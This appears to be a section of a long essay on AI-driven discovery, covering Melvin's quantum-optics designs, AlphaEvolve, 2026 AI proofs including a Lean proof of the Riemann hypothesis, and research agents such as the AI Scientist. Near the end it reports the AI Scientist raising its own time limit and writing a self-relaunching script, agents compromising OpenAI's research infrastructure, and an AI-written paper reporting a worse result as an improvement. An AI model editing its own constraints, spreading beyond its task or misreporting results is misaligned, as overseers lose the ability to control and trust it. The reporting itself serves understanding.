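*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that Krenn had expected the program to reach at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions by rearranging existing entanglement, but a later solution reached ten. Krenn first thought the program had a bug, according to Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived*. Krenn says on a Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light page that it took dozens of hours to work out that the solution used an unfamiliar trick.

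Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues (2016) named the trick in *Entanglement by Path Identity*. Certain crystals turn laser light into pairs of photons. Suppose crystals 1 and 2 produce horizontally polarised pairs, and crystals 3 and 4 produce vertically polarised ones. The experimenter lines up the crystals so that their photons leave along the same four paths, and counts only the cases in which a photon arrives on every path. This happens when crystals 1 and 2 both fire, or when 3 and 4 both fire. Any other combination of two crystals leaves a path empty. Because nothing reveals which pair of crystals fired, the two possibilities combine:

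|ψ⟩ = (|H,H,H,H⟩ + |V,V,V,V⟩)/√2

H and V stand for horizontal and vertical polarisation. The four photons are now entangled, although no crystal produced an entangled pair. Adding more crystals extends the method to more photons and more dimensions.

People can state this idea in words and have reused it. *Automated discovery of high-dimensional multipartite entanglement with photons that never interacted* (Arlt and Krenn, 2025) extended it to complex entanglement between distant photons that never met. Another of the program's solutions contained unusual number sequences, which Krenn's group looked up in an online encyclopedia. The only match pointed to graph theory, the mathematics of networks, and the group then described quantum experiments as graphs.

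In 1991 Zou, Wang and Mandel had already overlapped the paths of photons from two crystals, following a suggestion by Zhe-Yu Ou, but physicists had not explored this as a general way to create entanglement. Melvin produced an example that nobody had thought to try. Krenn's group recognised that it was interesting, removed the accidental details and worked out the general principle.

The same division of labour appeared with PyTheus, a successor to Melvin. Discover Magazine's *Human AI Collaboration Discovers Quantum Phenomenon Beyond Human Intuition* points out that people had to recognise that PyTheus's solution was new and could be generalised. Krenn's group has since tried to reduce this work with a system that writes code for producing designs, instead of returning a single layout. The University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum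 physics* (2026) reports that this makes the system's solutions easier to understand.

### Language models that rewrite programs

BACON and Melvin could combine only the operations and parts their designers had listed. A language model is a much more flexible generator because it can propose changes to almost any computer program.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which the company's researchers described in *Nature* in January 2024, first became known for its work on the cap set problem. The card game SET illustrates a small version of the problem. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, with three options for each. Three cards form a "set" if every feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. A cap set is a collection of cards that contains no "set". The largest cap set with four features has 20 cards, and mathematicians want to know how large cap sets can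 be with more features.

People wrote a fixed program that adds one card at a time and skips any that would complete a trio. The language model rewrote only the part that decides which cards to try first, and the scorer counted the cards in the result. With eight features, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 cards, while the previous record was 496. As with Melvin, the output was readable, so on a related problem the researchers were able to spot a symmetry in one of FunSearch's programs and use it to narrow the next search.

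AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies the same approach to longer programs and many more kinds of problem. The user provides instructions, a simple starting program and a scorer. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system repeatedly picks earlier programs from a database, asks language models to modify them, runs the results and saves the best correct ones. It also keeps some variety in the database so that the search does not settle too early on one approach. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that the models themselves do not learn from the target problem. AlphaEvolve works on a narrow task but relies on models with very broad training.

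Its most famous result concerns multiplying two 4 by 4 grids of numbers, or matrices. The standard method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it twice brings the 4 by 4 case down to 49. Later improvements apply to different kinds of numbers:

| Method | Multiplications | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
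| Strassen's method, used twice | 49 | All ordinary numbers |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | 47 | Arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0 |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | 48 | Complex numbers |
| Human adaptation of AlphaEvolve's method (2025) | 48 | Any system that allows division by 2 |

AlphaTensor, a more specialised DeepMind system, used reinforcement learning to search for such methods as if playing a game. The last row comes from *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025), which showed that a change of coordinates removes the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's method.

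Saving one multiplication matters because each entry can itself be a block of numbers, so the method also works on large matrices. For matrices with n rows, the work grows roughly as n^2.793 instead of n^2.807. Mathematicians know methods with much smaller exponents, but those are impractical. Extra additions can cancel out such a small gain. The first version without complex numbers needed 315 additions and other minor operations. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues reduced this to 204 in October (*Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, 2026). Their method then takes about 7.375 × n^2.793 operations, compared with 6 × n^2.807 for a standard refinement of Strassen's, so it uses fewer operations only for matrices with more than about a million rows. More elaborate variants of both methods lower the break-even point to a few thousand rows.

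*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved on it for 14. In a collection of more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction for about 75% and beat it for about 20%.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from May, reports that the system improved bounds for the travelling salesman problem and Ramsey numbers, reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%, and suggested quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier designs. It also designed a circuit that went into Google's next generation of AI chips. The mathematician Terence Tao says in the update that such tools let mathematicians quickly test a proposed inequality for counterexamples, which improves their intuition and makes proofs easier to find.

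These results are mostly better answers to questions that people had already made precise, so they belong in category A of the scale in the first section. The evolutionary search may also contribute less than people assume, since *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) finds that much simpler methods can perform about as well. If so, the results depend more on the underlying language model and on how people set up the problem.

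### Where the method stops

Setting up the problem takes more skill than it seems. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, found that users' first problem statements often don't suit the system. Its example is a request for a new lower bound on the kissing number in 24 dimensions, which is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. That request could not succeed, because mathematicians have known the exact answer, 196,560, since 1979. Even when a record can be beaten, a scorer that only checks whether a candidate beats it gives almost every candidate a zero, so the search has no direction. A better scorer gives partial credit, for instance by measuring how much the spheres overlap.

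The scorer must also be reliable. A search that tries millions of candidates will find ones that benefit from a mistake in the scorer as readily as good answers, since both earn high scores, so Krenn was right to suspect a bug first. Mathematics has strong protection against such mistakes because an exact calculation, or a proof checker such as Lean, can confirm the final answer.

Even a fast and reliable scorer measures only what somebody chose to measure, and that choice is often the conceptual step. Shalyt and colleagues argue that in physics, formulating the question is often the discovery itself. In computer science, for example, theorists had conjectured that if certain unusual networks existed, a particular problem about random networks would be hard for any computer. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes how AlphaEvolve recently found such networks with as many as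 163 nodes, when earlier computer searches had reached only 10. The search greatly strengthened the result, but the theorists had already worked out why such networks were worth looking for.

Path identity is the best example of a search producing something its scorer did not specify. Nobody had set Melvin the task of finding a new principle of entanglement. One emerged because the target was broad, the program could combine parts in unfamiliar ways, and a physicist was willing to spend days on a result that looked wrong. A person still had to notice the principle, since it added nothing to the score. Arlt, Gu and Krenn (2025) have since built AI-MANDEL, which generates its own ideas for quantum experiments and implements them, automating more of the choice of target.

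Melvin's success also depended on physicists having an accurate theory of quantum optics, because the experiments it investigated were all simulated. Krenn and colleagues thank Melvin for investigating 100 million experiments, which would have taken more than 270,000 years at one real experiment a day. Building the first design in a laboratory took more than three years.

Biology rarely offers such a shortcut. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Marinka Zitnik and colleagues (2026) contrast mathematics, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing, with biomedical research, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. This complicates Collins's view that molecular biology is one of the "closed" fields that suit computers because scientists agree on its basic entities and relationships. That agreement defines what a program should search for, but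 it doesn't make the tests faster.

Noisy tests cause a further problem. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 candidate drugs work, and that a test detects all 10 but also passes 5% of the others. About 50 useless drugs will pass along with the 10 good ones, so a program that builds on the drugs that pass will mostly be building on useless ones. Repeating each test would remove many of the useless drugs, but would also use up time and money that could go to testing new candidates.

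Researchers can use a predictor such as AlphaFold as a fast substitute for laboratory tests. The scores are only as accurate as the predictor, and a long search tends to drift towards candidates that the predictor overrates. Good predictors are also expensive to create. The computer scientist Jennifer Listgarten points out in Quanta Magazine that AlphaFold drew on experimental data that cost about $20 billion to produce. Few other fields have comparable data, and Listgarten expects they will need more experiments to get it.

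## Proofs and counterexamples found by AI in mathematics

Lean checks every step of a proof exactly, so a wrong proof cannot pass by luck the way a useless drug can pass a noisy test. Mathematics is therefore a good place to find out what AI can do when checking is not an obstacle. In 2024 the best AIs were specialized systems that solved competition problems for school students. By the end of 2026, general models had settled some of the most famous open questions in mathematics.

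### From olympiad specialists to general models

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind introduced in January 2024, combined a deduction engine with a language model. The engine applied the rules of geometry to a figure until it could derive nothing more. If it had not reached the goal, the language model added something to the figure, such as a point, and the engine tried again. Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles. Joining the midpoint of the third side to the opposite corner splits the triangle into two halves with matching sides, from which the engine can deduce that the angles are equal.

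Choosing which points to add to a figure is the creative step. To teach it, the developers generated random figures, had the engine derive everything it could, and traced each derived fact back to the points its proof needed. Sometimes the proof needed a point that was not in the statement of the fact. This produced about 100 million synthetic theorems with proofs, none of them from human mathematicians, and about 9 million required an added point.

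AlphaProof, a second Google DeepMind system, worked in Lean. A neural network proposed the next step of a proof, a search explored the alternatives, and every proof that Lean accepted became training data. The company had earlier used this reinforcement learning method for chess and Go. To provide practice material, another language model translated about a million problems into roughly 80 million formal statements. For a hard problem, AlphaProof could also generate many variants and train on those first.

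In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry 2 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five of the 609 contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved either of the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Their combined score was 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People translated the problems into formal language for the systems, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some problems, while contestants get nine hours for all six.

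Specialized systems held their lead over general models for a year. In July 2025, general models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contestants' time limit and without a formal checker.

Research problems were harder, and at the start of 2026 people still supplied many of the important ideas. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes how physicists used GPT-5.2 to find a formula for collisions of gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. The physicists knew which special case was worth studying and worked out small examples by hand. The model simplified their results and guessed a formula for any number of gluons, and another version of the model proved it in about 12 hours. OpenAI tried an internal model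 on First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had not yet published. The company reported solving six, but one of its prompts gave a large hint by naming the kind of argument to use.

### Open problems that fell in 2026

In May, OpenAI's internal model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which the first section introduced. A row of n evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs that are exactly one unit apart. A carefully scaled square grid gives more, about n^(1 + c/log log n) for some constant c. This exponent approaches 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that the exponent for the best arrangement does too. The disproof shows that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1+ε) such pairs.

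张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, senior author on the orbit study in the second section, considers this a real conceptual advance. Mullainathan thinks the model introduced some small new abstractions rather than finding the answer by brute force. He adds that it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, unlike Einstein, who leapt to an idea with no obvious precursor. His praise deserves some weight because he is sceptical about AI's ability to find physical laws. But the comparison with Einstein sets a very high standard. Most good human mathematics also combines existing ideas, and an abstraction can be valuable to other mathematicians even if its ingredients are old.

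**Navier–Stokes.** The next results concerned the equations for the flow of fluids such as water:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (how thick the fluid is) and f is any outside force. A second equation, ∇·u = 0, means that the fluid cannot be compressed. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for settling whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth or can "blow up", meaning it breaks down after a finite time.

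*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) recounts OpenAI's announcement on 8 September that AI had produced a blowup solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, and the dispute over credit that followed. At almost the same time, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released proofs of blowup for several related equations, including the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity (ν = 0). Their versions used a smooth external force.

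Alpöge and Buckmaster's proofs use a strategy from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tao (2026) explains that it repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying ripples to a slower flow, which amplifies them exponentially until they take over and the next layer can begin. Earlier work on similar equations had needed a force that was not fully smooth. The new arguments contained significant AI input, which Alpöge and Buckmaster had spent weeks reworking into an acceptable form before outside events made them publish early.

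On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved blowup for Navier–Stokes with no outside force (f = 0). They also proved it for Euler, with Matei Coiculescu. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the Navier–Stokes result as stronger than OpenAI's. AI again contributed heavily, but the proof follows one of the routes that experts expected, according to Tao (2026) in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. A computer first finds an approximate flow that repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then turns the approximation into an exact solution.

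A result described as "checked in Lean" can come with a written proof that Lean has not checked. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof may still be correct, but that would not guarantee that the written proof is correct.

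**3SUM and shortest paths.** In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two assumptions about how fast computers can solve basic problems. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. A simple method takes about n² steps, and theorists assumed that no method could lower the exponent. They assumed the same about finding the shortest route between every pair of n places in a network, for which a simple method takes about n³ steps. The paper lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

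The practical gain is negligible. For a list of a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1% smaller than n², and the new method's overheads could easily outweigh that. The result matters because theorists had used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard, and those arguments no longer hold. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified it and strengthened the result, so people had begun to make sense of the proof before publishing it.

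**Linear programming.** OpenAI released AI solutions to two more problems on 24 November. Sophie Huiberts (2026) calls them the two big open problems in optimisation in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* A linear program is the problem of finding the best plan under simple limits, such as the most profitable mix of products from fixed supplies of labour and steel. The possible plans form a shape with flat faces, and a best plan lies at one of its corners. The standard simplex method moves along the shape's edges from corner to corner, improving the plan at each step.

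The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that any two corners of the shape defined by a linear program are joined by a path of edges no longer than some fixed power of the problem's size. OpenAI's counterexample, which has been checked in Lean, shows that for any fixed power, some shapes have two corners joined only by longer paths. So no rule for choosing edges can make the simplex method fast in every case. The other solution is an algorithm that is always fast, and its number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. Given the counterexample, this algorithm must do something other than walk along the edges.

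People had already stated all of these problems, but how much more they helped varied widely. OpenAI released 722 papers in October, and Torres cites a Quanta Magazine report that counted 377 results in the release, most of them from a single prompt. A person who writes one prompt supplies little more than the question. The most famous result of the year involved much closer collaboration.

### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

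The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 455,052,511 primes below ten billion, and the standard formula overestimates this count by only 3,104. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is 100,000 for ten billion.

Riemann connected the primes to the zeta function,

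ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers, where the sum itself no longer makes sense. The values of s at which the function equals zero control the error in the count of primes. A zero whose real part is β adds a wave to the error that grows roughly like x^β. Leaving aside some harmless "trivial" zeros, the hypothesis puts every zero on the line where β = 1/2, and this keeps all the waves down to about √x.

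An August 2026 paper listing Claude as its author proved that, in the limit, at least two-thirds of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line. A human team had published a proof for slightly more than five-twelfths in 2020. Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, while Alpöge and Ralph Furman independently rederived the argument and took responsibility for communicating it. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* describes a coordinating agent that made sixty launches. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution, since a proof about most zeros leaves room for exceptions.

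The proof Alpöge announced on 20 November covers them all, as well as the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These relatives of the zeta function describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

#### Stepanov's method

Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for an easier relative of the Riemann hypothesis. This relative is a theorem about the number of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + x + 1, where x and y are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for a prime p, and the two sides only need to leave the same remainder when divided by p. The expected number is about p. For p = 101, the theorem guarantees between 81 and 121 solutions, so the error is again limited to a multiple of a square root.

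Stepanov's proof depends on repeated roots. The polynomial (x − 3)²(x − 5) has degree 3 and equals zero at 3 and 5. The root at 3 counts twice, so it has multiplicity 2. A polynomial never has more roots than its degree, even when roots are counted with multiplicity.

Now let N be the number of values of x for which the right-hand side of the equation leaves the same remainder as a nonzero square. This should be about half of all the values. Stepanov built a new polynomial with a root of multiplicity at least m at every one of them, so mN cannot exceed its degree. He could keep the degree down to roughly mp/2 + c(m² + p), where c is a constant. Dividing by m gives

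N ≤ p/2 + c(m + p/m).

If m = 1, the error term is about cp, which is too large to be useful. It is smallest when m is about √p, where it falls to 2c√p. For a prime near 10,000, raising the multiplicity from 1 to 100 cuts the error term from about 10,000c to 200c. A similar argument for the other values of x gives a lower limit.

This is hard to adapt to ordinary primes because whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity. For polynomials, one can detect a double root from the derivative, or rate of change, which is also zero there. A whole number such as 12 does not change, so it has no rate of change to examine.

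#### Who contributed what

In an account quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge describes trying to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified "toy" setting. One of them was new and had already made a famous result related to the hypothesis very simple to prove. Alpöge then guided the work to the right analogous setting for the real problem, and Claude took the lead from there.

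Alpöge's example of Claude's contribution involves the theta lift, an established operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different kind of symmetry. The ideas in the toy setting suggested linking such lifts in a chain, with each lift imitating some multiplicity. The proof deals with a sum that adds log p for every power of a prime p up to some limit X, and Claude proposed making the chain √X lifts long, or a thousand lifts when X is a million. Alpöge adds, "what else could it be?", perhaps because the best multiplicity in Stepanov's method was also about a square root.

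Alpöge writes that the toy setting "led us" to chains and credits Claude specifically with the length. Maier (2026), however, in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reads this account as crediting Claude with the whole idea of the chain. Alpöge also says there were tens of comparable steps.

In Alpöge's account, AI contributed to the ideas as well as the technical work. The timeline begins on 6 October with a "Stepanov determinant" that OpenAI had announced, so part of the human contribution started from another AI result. The steps that most impressed Alpöge near the end came from Claude. But an expert chose the problem, recognised a promising connection and steered the work for six weeks, and we cannot tell from the finished proof whether Claude would have found the same route alone. Alpöge also works for the company that makes Claude, although he had little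 personal reason to understate the human share.

Naskręcki's *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) divides the argument into three stages. The first, which contains nearly all the difficulty, uses the chains of theta lifts and other tools from modern number theory to show that certain sums over primes cannot rise much above a square-root limit in some arbitrarily distant ranges. The second uses a fairly standard argument to show that any zero to the right of the critical line would make the sums break that limit. The third rules out zeros to the left by symmetry, since each would have a mirror image on the right.

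### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, in 175,187 files with about 17 million lines and, by Maier's account, around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Alpöge considered the prose version, which the announcement listed at over 250,000 pages, unreadable. Alpöge later called that figure a joke, and the real length is about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

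Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained how to test AI-written Lean code in a Xena blog post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Someone must confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, and that the code compiles, proves that exact statement, and does not exploit a bug in the checker. The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof met all four conditions. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which was part of Lean's standard library, and two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved that statement unaltered.

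Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, and that some people feared an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an AI do this unless someone asked it to. As a precaution, volunteers ran the proof through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages, since the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes.

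On 25 November, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the shorter version's theorem statements are identical to the original's and that six checkers accepted it. A more readable edition has about 300,000 lines.

The length of a Lean proof is a poor measure of how much new mathematics it contains, because Lean code is long even when the argument is well understood. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude put into Lean takes up 13 million lines of code but only 129 pages on paper.

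### Are these conceptual breakthroughs?

A correct proof can leave mathematicians without the insight they wanted. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard on the Riemann proof: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". A proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones, but it does not identify the few key steps or show why a different approach would have failed.

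The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that something counts as a proof only if people can share it, follow it and gain understanding from it. By that definition, AI has not yet proved the Riemann hypothesis. In the earlier paper on pulsars and discovery described in the first section, Duede argued that a discoverer need not understand what they have found. The two positions are consistent if a proof must meet a higher standard than a discovery.

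But the definition leaves out an important effect of the Lean proof. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Those results no longer need the "if", whether or not anybody understands why the hypothesis is true. De Toffoli and Duede are more convincing about what mathematicians value in a proof than about whether this theorem is now established.

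A readable argument is not necessarily sound either. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written in ordinary mathematical prose, without AI. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also found that the whole argument rested on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself, so the draft did not prove it. Alpöge's code did prove the hypothesis, but no person had read it through.

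Terence Tao calls the work of turning a correct proof into an understood one "digestion". It includes explaining, refereeing and publishing the proof, as well as finding what he calls the "right proof rather than its first proof". In the 2026 lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao calls this last part the most valuable and argues that mathematicians should give less prestige to being first and more to digestion. Of the three results announced on 20 November, Tao considered the Euler proof the most digested, followed by Navier–Stokes and then the Riemann hypothesis.

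One risk is that nobody will do this work once the answer is known. Shortly before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Engineers and weather forecasters can already simulate fluids well, so the answer alone would change little for them. Mathematicians had hoped for ideas that would lead to further progress in the field.

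The Riemann proof has had plenty of attention. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Rubinstein used three AI systems to write a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory. It reduces the main estimate to thirteen simpler hypotheses but does not yet prove any of them outright. Another mathematician, Jimmie Adriazola, wrote a 73-page account with Claude that lists the steps it still takes on trust. AI is therefore also helping mathematicians understand the proof, although Tao thinks its explanations tend to dwell on trivialities and rush the interesting parts.

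So far, only part of the new idea can be stated in words. Its central move is to use a long chain of theta lifts to do for whole numbers what repeated roots do for polynomials, and specialists can learn something from that description. But the reason the chain gives a strong enough estimate is still spread over tens of thousands of lines of code.

Early evidence that the method can be reused is encouraging. McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended it to the "extended" Riemann hypothesis for whole families of number systems, though the result so far depends on three published theorems being correct. But the new problems are closely related to the old one, and nobody has yet used the chains on a distant problem, as people did with calculus.

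The 2026 results go beyond the record-breaking constructions in the previous section. The Riemann proof contains a new method, and the unit-distance disproof contains small new abstractions. Neither has yet reorganised a field, and Alpöge seems to think the concepts needed to do so are still missing. McBurnett quotes Alpöge as taking any real difficulty as a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment". If that is right, a much shorter proof should exist once someone finds better definitions, and the 17 million lines are useful mainly as a place to look for those definitions.

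## Agents that carry out research projects from idea to paper

In most of the mathematical results above, a person supplied the question and a computer could check the answer. Researchers in other fields also have to find a question, design experiments, decide whether the results mean anything and write them up. Since 2024, several groups have built agents that attempt the whole process. Most of them work on machine learning, where the experiments are programs and don't require a laboratory.

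### How the AI Scientist works

The best-known example is the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with university researchers in Oxford and Vancouver. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, describe the first version. It relies on an existing language model, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a coding assistant called Aider. People give it a template, which is a short working program that trains a small neural network, for example on the works of Shakespeare. The system then goes through six steps:

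1. The language model proposes ideas for changing the template, and rates each one for interest, novelty and feasibility.
2. It searches a database of papers and drops ideas that are too similar to published work.
3. Aider edits the code to carry out the idea. If the program crashes, Aider gets the error message and up to four more attempts.
4. The system runs the experiment, takes notes and plans the next one, for up to five rounds.
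5. It writes a paper section by section from its notes and plots, then adds references.
6. A separate program, also built on a language model, reviews the paper using the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

Each paper cost about $10 to $15. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed 51 ideas for improving diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. It rated 49 of them as novel, so the novelty check filtered out very little. It completed papers on 38 of the ideas, and their average review score was 3.8, compared with about 6 for papers accepted at NeurIPS. GPT-4o also started with 51 ideas but completed only 16 papers.

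Lu and colleagues closely examined one of the system's better papers. The system had split a network into two branches, one for overall shape and one for fine detail, and the results mostly improved. On one dataset the error rose from 0.090 to 0.093, which the paper reported as a "3.3% improvement". The paper also named a computer chip, incorrectly, although the system had no way of knowing which chip it was running on.

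More importantly, the paper's explanation was doubtful. Because of a coding mistake, the "detail" branch received no more detail than the other. Lu and colleagues suspected that the network improved because it now resembled a "mixture of experts", a well-known design in which different parts of a network specialise. They compared the system to an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea competently but may not understand why it works.

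An independent test, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), was less favourable. Five of twelve ideas failed because the system could not fix its own coding errors. In another experiment, it was supposed to compare four values of a setting but used the same value every time. This made the comparison meaningless, and the system did not detect the problem.

### The version that passed peer review

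The second version writes its own starting program instead of needing a template, then tries many branching variations. It marks the ones that crash, tries to repair some of them, and builds on the most promising of the rest. The search has four stages: getting a basic version to work, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and removing components one at a time to see which ones matter. A model that can read images also checks the plots. According to the blog post *AI Scientist-v2*, the experiments cost $15 to $20 per run, the writing about $5 more, and the ideas a few dollars.

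Lu, Lu and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, another leading conference, with the organisers' agreement, and report the results in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (*Nature*, 2026). Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, which would very probably have been enough for acceptance, and the team then withdrew it as planned. The other two fell short. Sakana AI describes the successful paper as the first fully AI-generated one to pass rigorous human peer review.

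That description is accurate but incomplete. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team's researchers thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. The accepted paper reported that a technique had failed to improve how neural networks learn, which suited a workshop about negative results. *Nature*'s editorial, reprinted as The Point's *AI scientists are changing research* (2026), called the finding perhaps unusually "underwhelming" and said the editors were interested in how the system had produced it.

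People also picked out the most promising ideas, experiments and drafts along the way. Lu and colleagues point out that without this filtering the same papers would still have existed, along with many others, at a greater total cost. But somebody would still have had to find the good ones, and the automated reviewer was not well suited to the job. On papers from 2025, its "balanced accuracy" of 66% matched that of human reviewers in an earlier study. This figure averages how often a reviewer is right about good papers and about bad ones, and it hides a large difference:

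| Reviewer | Accepted papers it should have rejected | Rejected papers it should have accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 17% | 52% |
| Automated reviewer | 52% | 17% |

A scorer that passes half of the bad papers is a poor filter for a system that can write hundreds of papers a week.

### How it changed its own time limit

During tests of the first version, the developers limited how long each experiment could run. When some experiments took too long, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making its code faster. *AI Finds A Way* reports that the system changed the limit from two hours to four. In another run, the system wrote a script that kept relaunching itself until somebody stepped in.

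The system was allowed to edit the code that set the time limit, and raising the limit gets rid of a time-out error just as surely as speeding up the experiment, so we don't need to suppose that it wanted more freedom. Being able to edit the code was sometimes useful. The developers had forgotten to create a folder for the results of one set of experiments, and the system found and fixed the mistake in every successful run.

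Still, the episode shows that a system with a narrow task can take a wide range of actions. The AI Scientist was only supposed to run small machine-learning experiments, but it could also rewrite the rules of those experiments. Lu and colleagues recommended running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts its access to storage and the internet.

Larger versions of this problem have since appeared. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company discovered in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page, which the company had not disclosed.

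### How much research AI does at the leading laboratories

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that the company would have an AI research intern by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this judgment on its own measurements. The definition leaves the choice of research question to people, so a system could meet it without being able to choose one.

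By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this ratio shows how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. A day an agent spends on a dead end counts as much as a day it spends fixing a serious bug.

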